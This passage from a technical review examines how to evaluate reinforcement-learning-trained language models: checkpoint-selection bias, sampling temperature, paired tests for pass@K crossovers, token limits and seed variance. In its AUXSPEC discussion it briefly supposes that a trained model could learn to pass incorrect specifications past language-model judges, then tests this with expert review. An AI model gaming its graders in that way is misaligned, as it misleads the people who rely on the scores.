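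In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small Qwen model on rewards from a language model that graded answers against a checklist. They scored ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts and reported the best, which raised the mean score from 0.756 to 0.795. They acknowledge that they used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to measure the gain, and that their p-value of 0.032 does not account for this.

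Their reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If training had achieved nothing and the ten checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the best would still appear to have gained about 0.026. Real checkpoints share prompts and much of their training, so the bias from choosing the best one is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the 0.039 gain. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant, but because they changed both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

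The bias can be much larger when selection happens repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that keep proposing changes to a language-model system and accept those that pass a test on a fixed set of examples. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on those examples exceeded the gain on 300 held-out ones by an average of 1.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on how many examples were used for selection.

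Checkpoint selection can also affect a comparison if one method gains more from it than another. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares reporting each run's best checkpoint with reporting the checkpoint at a fixed training budget. Choosing the best checkpoint added 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new one. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

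One simple remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another, as *PragReST* (2026) does with a selection set that shares no items with its test benchmarks. The other is to skip selection and report only final checkpoints, as Zhang and Zhang do with 32 newly sampled responses per problem.

A separate selection set removes the bias in the reported score, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice of checkpoint. In one set of 12 comparisons in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), picking the checkpoint with the highest validation reward never gave the best result. The selection rule also needs to suit the reported measure. Someone who plans to report best-of-32 should pick checkpoints by mean reward only after checking that the two measures rise and fall together.

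### Sampling temperature

Changing the temperature changes the whole reward distribution, so it can change all four measures. Any comparison of two training methods is therefore specific to the temperatures used.

The best temperature often rises with K, as Chen and colleagues found for Codex. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that the usual explanation, that variety helps more when there are more tries, is incomplete for 0/1 rewards. On a single prompt, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance of success on one try. This always increases with p, so the temperature that maximizes p also maximizes pass@K for every K. The best temperature across prompts can change with K only because different prompts favour different temperatures, and a larger K gives more influence to the hard ones.

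In one of Jeong's examples, half the prompts are easy, with success probability 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with probability 0.25 + 0.15t. The temperature between 0 and 1 that maximizes pass@K is 0 for K = 1 or 2, 0.54 for K = 5 and 0.67 for K = 10. Moving from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 0.425 to 0.375 but raises pass@10 from 0.972 to 0.990. In another example the best temperature falls as K grows, so although it usually rises with K, it doesn't have to.

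With graded rewards, the best temperature can depend on K even for a single prompt. Generators C and D from the earlier example could be the same model at a low and a high temperature, with D overtaking C at K = 9.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four language models on programming, maths and reasoning about people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The ideal mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some value of K. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature separately for each K.

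A shared temperature can also favour one of the methods. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0 while its fine-tuned version stayed fairly stable. A comparison at 1.2 would therefore have favoured the fine-tuned model, and the paper's main experiments use 0.6, where both did well. Even a modest change in temperature can shift a score by a few points. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned model's pass@256 on 120 competition problems was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8.

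The choice of sampling temperatures sometimes affects the conclusion. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead at every number of samples. When the samples covered temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the base model solved about as many problems as the fine-tuned one.

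Image generators have a similar setting, the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the caption steers the image. On Wang and Ying's complex captions, the base model had a mean reward of 0.100 at a scale of 1.0 and 0.180 at 4.5. One fine-tuned version scored 0.183 at 1.0, which is 0.083 higher than the base model at the same scale but about the same as the base model at 4.5. The first comparison shows what training changed at a fixed scale, and the second is closer to the gain for a user already running the base model at 4.5.

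If a product will run at a fixed temperature, that is the temperature to test. Otherwise, the fairest comparison uses each generator's best temperature for each K, chosen on separate prompts for the same reason as with checkpoints. Every generator should be tested over the same range of temperatures, since a method tested at more settings has more chances of a lucky score.

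## When is a difference between two methods real?

If one method scores 62% on the validation prompts and another scores 60%, the gap might disappear with different prompts, with new outputs from the same two generators, or with generators retrained from another random seed. Variation between training runs matters when claiming that one training method is better than another, but not when choosing between two finished checkpoints. A crossover is harder to establish than a gap at a single K because it requires two gaps with opposite signs.

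### Prompts and outputs

Part of the noise is easy to remove. A hard prompt lowers both generators' scores, so if we subtract one score from the other on each prompt before averaging, the shared difficulty cancels out. For mean reward, the variance of the estimated difference is then

(V_prompts + V_outputs / n) / m

where m is the number of prompts and n is the number of outputs each generator draws per prompt. V_prompts is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the generators, and V_outputs is the sum of their per-prompt variances. For best-of-K the second term is more complicated, but it still shrinks as n grows, while the first doesn't.

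*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one output per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many outputs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Very small prompt sets can even put the methods in the wrong order. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement-learning runs, Verma (2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it to 500 samples.

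### Why separate error bars can't establish a crossover

The points on a pass@K curve from K = 1 to 128 are not independent measurements, because they are all estimated from the same outputs. Suppose a generator gets 5 of 128 outputs right on some prompt. The estimates are 0.852 for pass@40 and 0.860 for pass@41. One more correct output, by luck, would have raised them to 0.900 and 0.907, and raised the estimates at nearby values of K by similar amounts. If the difference between two methods' curves stays below zero over a long range of K, the cause can therefore be a single piece of bad luck.

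If each K has its own 95% interval, each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses is higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, makes the intervals too wide because it treats neighbouring points as if they were unrelated. With 128 values of K, it would widen each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to about 3.55. The right width is between these and depends on how closely the points move together.

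### A paired test for crossovers

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, estimates that width from the data:

1. For each prompt and each K, estimate pass@K for the fine-tuned generator and for its base model with the usual unbiased formula, and subtract the second from the first.
2. At each K, average the differences over the prompts and calculate the standard error of the average.
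3. Draw one random number per prompt from a standard normal distribution. Multiply the prompt's deviation from the average by that number, using the same number at every K, and average the results over the prompts. This gives one simulated curve of sampling error.
4. Divide the simulated error at each K by the standard error there, and record the largest absolute value on the curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times (Yang used 4,000), and find the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.
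6. Draw a band of c standard errors on either side of the average difference at every K.

With enough prompts, the band contains the entire true curve about 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some K and entirely below zero at a larger K. The band also gives a range for the first K at which the fine-tuned generator falls behind, from the K where the band first stops being entirely above zero to the K where it is first entirely below.

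Using the same random number for a prompt at every K keeps that prompt's errors correlated across K in the simulation, as they are in the real data. This makes the test more sensitive. When Yang simulated data for one pair of models with a true loss at large K, a test for any loss detected it 22% of the time with the shared number, compared with 11% with Bonferroni.

The table shows the method applied to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on maths problems. Yang drew 128 outputs from this model and 128 from its base model on each of 1,060 competition problems.

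| K | Fine-tuned minus base, pass@K | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.076 | +0.066 to +0.086 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.001 to +0.020 |
| 24 | −0.001 | −0.012 to +0.009 |
| 48 | −0.009 | −0.021 to +0.002 |
| 61 | −0.012 | −0.025 to −0.0001 |
| 128 | −0.020 | −0.036 to −0.004 |

Here c is about 2.55. The average difference turns negative at K = 22, but given the data, the first loss could be anywhere from K = 11 to K = 61. A 95% interval computed for K = 48 alone would just exclude zero, but the band includes it.

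### How many published crossovers hold up?

Yang first tested nine public checkpoints against their base models on 1,000 maths problems, half of them from DeepScaleR's own training collection. The length limits ranged from 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is ordinary in this literature. Six of the nine curves visibly crossed zero, but only one met the criterion. That curve was for a 7-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, and its band dropped below zero from K = 114, by less than 0.001.

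That result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who tests many checkpoints at the 5% level will find some false losses, so Yang applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.0125 (0.05/4). The 7-billion-parameter model's p-value for a loss at some K was 0.017. That model was one of four SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints that *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* had used as leading evidence of crossovers.

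The audit leaves most of these crossovers unproven, but failing the test doesn't mean that there is no crossover. ProRL-1.5B, another fine-tuned version of DeepScaleR's base model, visibly crossed at K = 56. Yang estimated that if the true curve resembled the one fitted to ProRL's data, an experiment of that size (1,000 prompts, 256 outputs each) would confirm the crossover only 14% of the time.

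Yang then collected the 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, set the analysis plan before sampling, and raised the token limit to about 32,000.

| Fine-tuned model | Difference at K = 1 | Difference at K = 128 | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | K = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | K = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | none supported |
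| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | none supported |

Both 1.5B crossovers remained significant after the Holm correction, so crossovers do happen, but they are small. Each model gained 8 to 11 points on a single try and lost about 2 points at 128 tries. The two 7B models used different training recipes as well as a larger base model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size made the difference.

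### The length limit can change the verdict

Most evaluations stop an output when it reaches a maximum number of tokens. An output cut off before the final answer counts as wrong, even if the model was on course to solve the problem. Base models often write longer solutions than their fine-tuned versions, so a tight limit can lower their scores more. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model at three limits, using the same 1,000 prompts each time.

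| Token limit | Base outputs cut off | DeepScaleR outputs cut off | Difference at K = 1 | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +0.191 | none visible |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +0.083 | visible, but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +0.076 | supported |

DeepScaleR's lead shrank by more than half when the token limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000. The lower limit had also hidden the crossover by reducing the base model's score at large K.

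A token limit can also bias the comparison against the fine-tuned models. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model at K = 1, and the results did not support a crossover at larger K. When Yang cut the limit to 2,000 tokens, 61% to 82% of the fine-tuned models' outputs reached it, compared with 50% of the base model's. Both fine-tuned models then scored significantly below the base model at every K up to 64.

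Even with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model was cut off on 7.8% of its outputs for the competition problems, compared with 0.7% for DeepScaleR. Letting the base model finish could only increase DeepScaleR's deficit at large K, but it could shrink DeepScaleR's lead at small K, which the crossover also depends on. Yang found that the crossover would still be supported even if up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off outputs had turned out correct.

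The right token limit depends on the purpose. If a product stops outputs at 8,000 tokens, scores at that limit reflect what its users will experience, and shorter solutions are an advantage. A claim about which problems a model can solve at all needs a limit that few outputs reach. In either case, readers need to know how often each model's outputs were cut off to interpret the scores.

### More prompts or more outputs?

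DeepScaleR's lower score than the base model at K = 128 shows why the number of prompts matters. With 128 outputs per prompt, the pass@128 estimate for a prompt is 1 if any output is correct and 0 otherwise. The base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR never solved, and DeepScaleR solved 12 that the base model never did, so the difference is −21/1,060, or −0.020. It comes entirely from those 45 problems, and another set of 1,060 could easily have contained a few more or fewer of either kind. Drawing more outputs for the same problems doesn't remove that uncertainty.

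Increasing the number of prompts, m, reduces both terms of the variance formula, while increasing the number of outputs per prompt, n, reduces only the second. Yang compared two ways of allocating about a million outputs to detect the loss suggested by DeepScaleR's 16,000-token data, at a significance level of 0.01. Testing 4,000 prompts with 128 outputs per prompt from each model would detect the loss 88% of the time, compared with only 49% for 1,000 prompts with 512 outputs. The loss suggested by ProRL's data is smaller, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 8,000 prompts with 256 outputs each. Yang therefore recommends drawing enough outputs per prompt to cover the largest K of interest and using the remaining outputs for more prompts.

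But good prompts with checkable answers are often scarce, and a benchmark has a fixed number of them, so the first few extra outputs per prompt are worth drawing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that with one output per question, the noise from outputs usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from outputs. If it were exactly half, averaging ten outputs per question would reduce the total variance by 72%, and averaging a hundred by 79%, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten, at least for mean reward.

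### How much do training runs vary?

Yang's band compares two fixed checkpoints. Retraining with the same method and a different random seed would give a different generator, because the seed affects which outputs the program samples and learns from. Using more prompts or sampling more outputs from the same two checkpoints can't measure this variation.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with GRPO and with a variant called Cue-GRPO, using three seeds for each. The scores are percentages on problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

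| Seed | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

GRPO leads at pass@1 with two of the three seeds and Cue-GRPO leads with the third, so the mean reward doesn't show which method is better. Cue-GRPO leads at pass@256 with all three. The paper's main experiment used seed 42, which happens to show the largest lead for Cue-GRPO on both measures. Comparing runs with different seeds could reverse the pass@256 ranking, since GRPO scored 47.8 with seed 42 and Cue-GRPO scored 46.7 with each of the other two.

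Three wins out of three are fairly weak evidence that one method is better, because one of two equally good methods would win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. The pass@256 scores are also consistent with a test set of 90 problems, on which the leads would be only three, four and two problems, and repeating the training doesn't make up for a small set of prompts.

A lead is more likely to be real when it is large relative to its variation between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO on six maths benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VEPO led in mean accuracy by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points over three seeds, and at pass@32 by 1.3, 1.4 and 1.2 points. Those leads are large and steady enough to take seriously. *QLPO* (2026), whose method aims at shorter answers, reports accuracies of 69.0 ± 0.4 for QLPO and 68.7 ± 0.5 for GRPO over three seeds. An 80%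 chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points would require roughly 36 runs of each method. The paper rightly treats the accuracy difference as small relative to the noise.

For average accuracy, a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point between seeds seems fairly typical. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 1.4 to 2.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a similar margin of ±2 points on estimated final performance, based on three runs of one recipe. These figures are rough because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Variation can also be greater at large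 K. In the table, GRPO's scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points at pass@256, compared with 0.6 at pass@1.

Some of this apparent variation comes from the evaluation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical training runs and found a spread of about 1.6 to 2.0 points in their average scores. But evaluating one of the checkpoints a second time changed its score by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most individual benchmarks.

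Training can also be far less stable than this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on random rewards with 32 seeds. The score changed by more than ten points in 16 of the runs, and in four of those it rose. A researcher who tried five such runs and reported the best would have about an even chance of reporting a gain of more than ten points, even though the rewards carried no information about which outputs were good.

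An effect can be statistically significant in one training run and reverse in another. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning in three runs trained with a reward for accuracy. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own. A single run can justify choosing one checkpoint over another, but ranking the methods requires several runs of each, with each run treated as one observation.

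Comparing mean reward may take fewer repeated runs for image generators. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model, with three seeds per method and scored it with PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. The new method averaged 23.56 and the older one 23.22, with standard deviations across seeds of about 0.015 and 0.013. The gap is more than twenty times either standard deviation, but the comparison covers only the mean, so it doesn't show how much best-of-K varies from run to run.

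## Do the metrics disagree for language models trained on checkable answers?

The metrics often disagree once K reaches the tens or hundreds. On maths and programming problems, reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, but the base model gains more from extra attempts. In some experiments the base model eventually solves more problems than the trained model, while in others the trained model stays ahead at every K tested. The ranking of two training methods can also reverse as K grows.

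### Base models that catch up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that fine-tuned models led on a single try, but their base models overtook them on every benchmark plotted, at values of K in the tens or hundreds. The maths models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and the team also tested models for programming and for maths problems with diagrams. K went up to 128 on the larger problem sets and to 1,024 on small competition sets. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its fine-tuned version at K = 128.

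Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and adds no new ones. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems with a success rate near 1 and reduced the number with a rate of 0.1 or 0.2, but it also increased the number with a rate of 0. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its fine-tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the base model solved four that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the base model missed.

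They also calculated the probability that the base model assigns to solutions written by the fine-tuned model. It was about the same as the probability the base model assigns to the more likely of its own solutions. This check used only two problems, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Whether a model "could already find" a correct solution depends on K. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if K were astronomically large, so their claim is about practical numbers of tries.

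The clearest evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they fine-tuned themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
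| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Someone choosing a checkpoint would pick the last one by mean reward and the first one by pass@256.

The same table is a reason to doubt that base models always win at large K. After 150 steps the trained model had lost almost nothing on Omni-MATH and was slightly ahead on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues also trained the base model with five other algorithms. All six trained models beat the base model at K = 256 on MATH-500, but only by one to six problems out of 500, which is too few to prove much.

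Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model throughout the pass@K curve. Yue and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the limit comes from reinforcement learning itself, since the distilled model learned from another model's solutions.

### Would longer training help, and how many answers are lucky?

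Yang describes two replies to this work. ProRL (2025) argues that the training runs were too short, and that prolonged training on varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues object to the metric, because a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. They argue that training improves the reasoning, which shows up in a version of pass@K that counts a try only if its reasoning is also valid.

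The 450-step run above doesn't settle the argument about longer training, because it used a single set of 2,000 problems and ProRL's recipe depends on variety. Yang's test of ProRL-1.5B is more relevant. That model still fell behind its base model on the 1,060 competition problems, so prolonged training didn't remove the crossover on maths problems of that kind. It may still help on other kinds of task, which the test didn't cover.

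Lucky guesses can raise pass@K a great deal when K is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Such guessing would add almost nothing to pass@1, but at least one of 1,024 guesses would be right 64% of the time. A base model that guesses in many different ways could therefore score well at K = 1,024 without being able to solve the problems.

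Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the fine-tuned model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because their answers were too easy to guess. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model produced a sound solution to five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the fine-tuned model to four of six.

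So most of these rare successes were genuine, but on AIME the base model's advantage in sound solutions was limited to one problem. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

### A trained model that stays ahead

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, found a large gain from reinforcement learning at every K they tested. Their task was to turn a description of a programming problem into a formal specification, written in the proof language Lean, that states exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,492 examples before applying reinforcement learning. The "base model" in their comparison is this fine-tuned model, which had already learned the format.

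On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. At K = 256, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. With eight tries, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The difference is even more one-sided when the two models are compared problem by problem.

| Solved within 256 tries | Problems |
|---|---|
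| By both models | 256 |
| Only by the trained model | 33 |
| Only by the starting model | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

If the models were equally good, a split of 33 to 1 or worse would happen less than once in a hundred million times. The starting model might still catch up beyond K = 256, since the gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at K = 128 to 10.6. But its gains were shrinking too, with the last three doublings of K adding 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the starting model would level off at roughly 91%. This crude extrapolation makes a crossover look unlikely at any practical K.

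Training and scoring used the same criteria. A specification had to pass tests and satisfy several language-model judges, so the trained model could have learned to get incorrect specifications past the judges. When Wang and colleagues had experts read 100 accepted specifications, 90 were correct. Pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, an outside benchmark that compares each specification with a human-written reference. False acceptances probably inflate the scores a little, but they seem unlikely to explain a lead of 32 problems.

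The graded reward may explain why this case differs from the maths results. With a 0/1 reward, GRPO-style training learns nothing from a group of outputs that all fail. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, for example 0.1 to an output that didn't compile and 0.2 to one that compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the groups for specification tasks no output passed, yet the rewards still differed within 88% of those groups, so the model could improve on problems it wasn't yet solving. This explanation is plausible but untested, since none of their three ablation runs replaced the graded reward with a 0/1 one. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier report that prolonged reinforcement learning extends a model's range most where the starting model is weak, and theirs started with a success rate of only 18.7%.

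### Training methods that change places

We can tell whether training narrowed a generator by comparing it with its base model. Someone choosing between training methods also needs to know whether the ranking of those methods depends on the metric. Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms includes an example. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every output gets the same reward and samples replacements.

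| Problems | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, DAPO | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training set | 26.1 | 31.4 | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| Omni-MATH, test set | 25.1 | 26.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| MATH-500 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 97.2 | 96.4 |

On all three sets, DAPO leads at K = 1 but trails at K = 256, where the deficits are about four, eleven and four problems. The three sets also test the same two trained models, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen with a new training seed.

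Zhang and Zhang report a case in which a method's lead grows with K. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and with two methods that compare outputs by an adjusted reward. The adjusted reward is the ordinary reward minus a penalty that grows as the output becomes more probable than under a reference copy of the model. At the ideal solution, every output for a prompt has the same adjusted reward. AGRO, the older method, moves the model towards that solution by reducing the variance of the adjusted rewards. Their own method, GGPO, uses a different measure of how far the model is from the solution.

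Averaged over three training seeds, single-try accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 42.6% for GRPO, 45.1% for AGRO and 46.6% for GGPO, a lead of about 1.5 points for GGPO. At K = 32, GGPO scored 73.9% and the better of the other two 69.4%, a lead of about 4.5 points. Both metrics rank GGPO first, but mean reward greatly understates GGPO's lead for someone who can check 32 answers.

The K = 32 figures come from a single training seed. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.2 points at K = 1, but it could be larger at K = 32. The order at K = 1 also depends on whether the reference copy in AGRO and GGPO changes during training. Zhang and Zhang replaced it with the current model every 160 updates. When they kept the original copy throughout, GGPO fell to 33.0% and AGRO to 41.5%, both below GRPO.

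GGPO may gain more from extra tries because of its update rule. The rule gives the largest push to the correct outputs for a prompt whose probability has grown least relative to the reference copy. This works against the tendency for one correct solution to crowd out the others. The total push towards correct outputs is also greatest when only one output in the group is correct, which favours hard prompts.

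GGPO also scored well above the base model, which reached 62.7% at K = 32. This doesn't contradict the crossovers found elsewhere, because many of them appear only at larger K.

### Prompts that lock onto a wrong answer

Training can improve one prompt and damage another that was equally hard for the base model, so a crossover doesn't necessarily mean that easy prompts improved and hard ones got worse. In Yang's data, ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 tries. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The results were almost the same in each half of the outputs (53 and 52 successes out of 64 for the first problem, none in either half for the second), so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

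This kind of split lowers pass@K even when the mean doesn't fall. Suppose a base model solves each of two prompts with probability 0.01, which gives a pass@256 of 0.92. Training raises one probability to 0.02 and lowers the other to 0.0001. The average success rate rises from 0.01 to 0.01005, but average pass@256 falls to 0.51 because even 256 tries rarely solve the second prompt.

Yang calls a prompt locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked prompts among the competition problems (3.1%). Removing them turns each model's deficit at K = 128 into a lead of about 1 point, but this had to happen, because they are the only prompts on which the trained model does worse than the base model at that K. A more informative control is to remove the 33 hardest prompts that the base model solved, chosen without looking at the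 trained model's results, and both crossovers remain when this is done.

Some prompts are probably locked only by chance. A model that solves a prompt once in 128 tries on average will fail all of another 128 tries about 37% of the time, even if it hasn't changed. But chance can't explain all of them. In an earlier experiment with ProRL, Yang drew 4,352 outputs for each of 22 locked prompts and still got no correct answer on 13 of them.

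More than 99% of the outputs for locked prompts ended normally with a properly formatted answer, so neither the length limit nor the answer checker caused the wrong answers. On the competition problems, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the outputs for locked prompts, compared with 32% for similarly hard prompts that weren't locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

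Yang then tried to get ProRL to solve nine of its locked prompts by supplying the beginning of a correct solution from the base model and letting ProRL continue. None of the continuations succeeded with up to 128 tokens supplied, 2.3% succeeded with 2,048, and 17.2% succeeded with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. In one probability problem, where the correct answer was 179/250, ProRL's reasoning reached the necessary step but then discarded it. ProRL answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 outputs.

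Yang derives a formula for an idealised form of training that shows why two equally hard prompts can change differently. Part of the effect of this training is to sharpen the model's existing probabilities. Suppose the one correct answer has probability 0.10 on both prompts. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 0.90, while on the second, 90 different wrong answers have 0.01 each. If we sharpen the probabilities in a simple way, by squaring and rescaling them, the correct answer falls to about 0.01 on the first prompt and rises to about 0.53 on the second. The reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both prompts, so the difference between them remains.

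Yang's fitted models suggest that, on average, training raises success rates on hard prompts, but the effect varies widely among the hardest. The base model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 tries. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, while the success rate on the others typically rose sevenfold. Enough of the hardest problems go unsolved after training to reverse the ranking at large K.

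### GRPO and supervised fine-tuning from the same base model

Because public models differ in their training data, length of training and much else, Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 outputs, or with a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. For the fifth, Yang used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce the worked solutions that were available for 1,405 problems in the training pool.

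Yang tested all of them on 3,000 new problems, first with 256 outputs per problem and then with 4,096 for the 700 hardest.

| Training | First K below the base model | Difference from base at K = 4,096 | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.0033 | −0.0097 to +0.0030 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.0057 | −0.0122 to +0.0009 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.0053 | −0.0121 to +0.0014 |
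| GRPO, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.0047 | −0.0110 to +0.0017 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +0.0080 | +0.0023 to +0.0137 |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near K = 200 and stayed behind. Only the model with groups of eight passed Yang's full test for a crossover, and its band is below zero at some values of K under 4,096 but not at 4,096 itself. The agreement among the four is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang compared them all with the same base-model outputs on the same problems. A lucky base-model sample would have made all four look worse.

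In this experiment, the ranking of two training methods reverses as K grows. On a single try, GRPO with groups of eight gained 23 points over the base model and supervised fine-tuning gained 12. At K = 4,096, the GRPO model solved 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the supervised model solved 24 more. The better method therefore depends on whether a user has one try or thousands, although the gap between the two at K = 4,096 is only 41 problems in 3,000.

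The number of distinct answers per problem fits the locking explanation. The base model averaged 18.2, the supervised model 8.6, and the GRPO models between 4.0 and 4.4.

Supervised fine-tuning had worked solutions to learn from, while GRPO had only right-or-wrong rewards, so the comparison between the algorithms is uneven. The result resembles Yue and colleagues' finding about solutions from a stronger model. It doesn't mean that supervised fine-tuning is always better at large K, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning produced the large gain at K = 256. Yang's runs were also short, with 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

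### When must a gain in pass@1 cost something?

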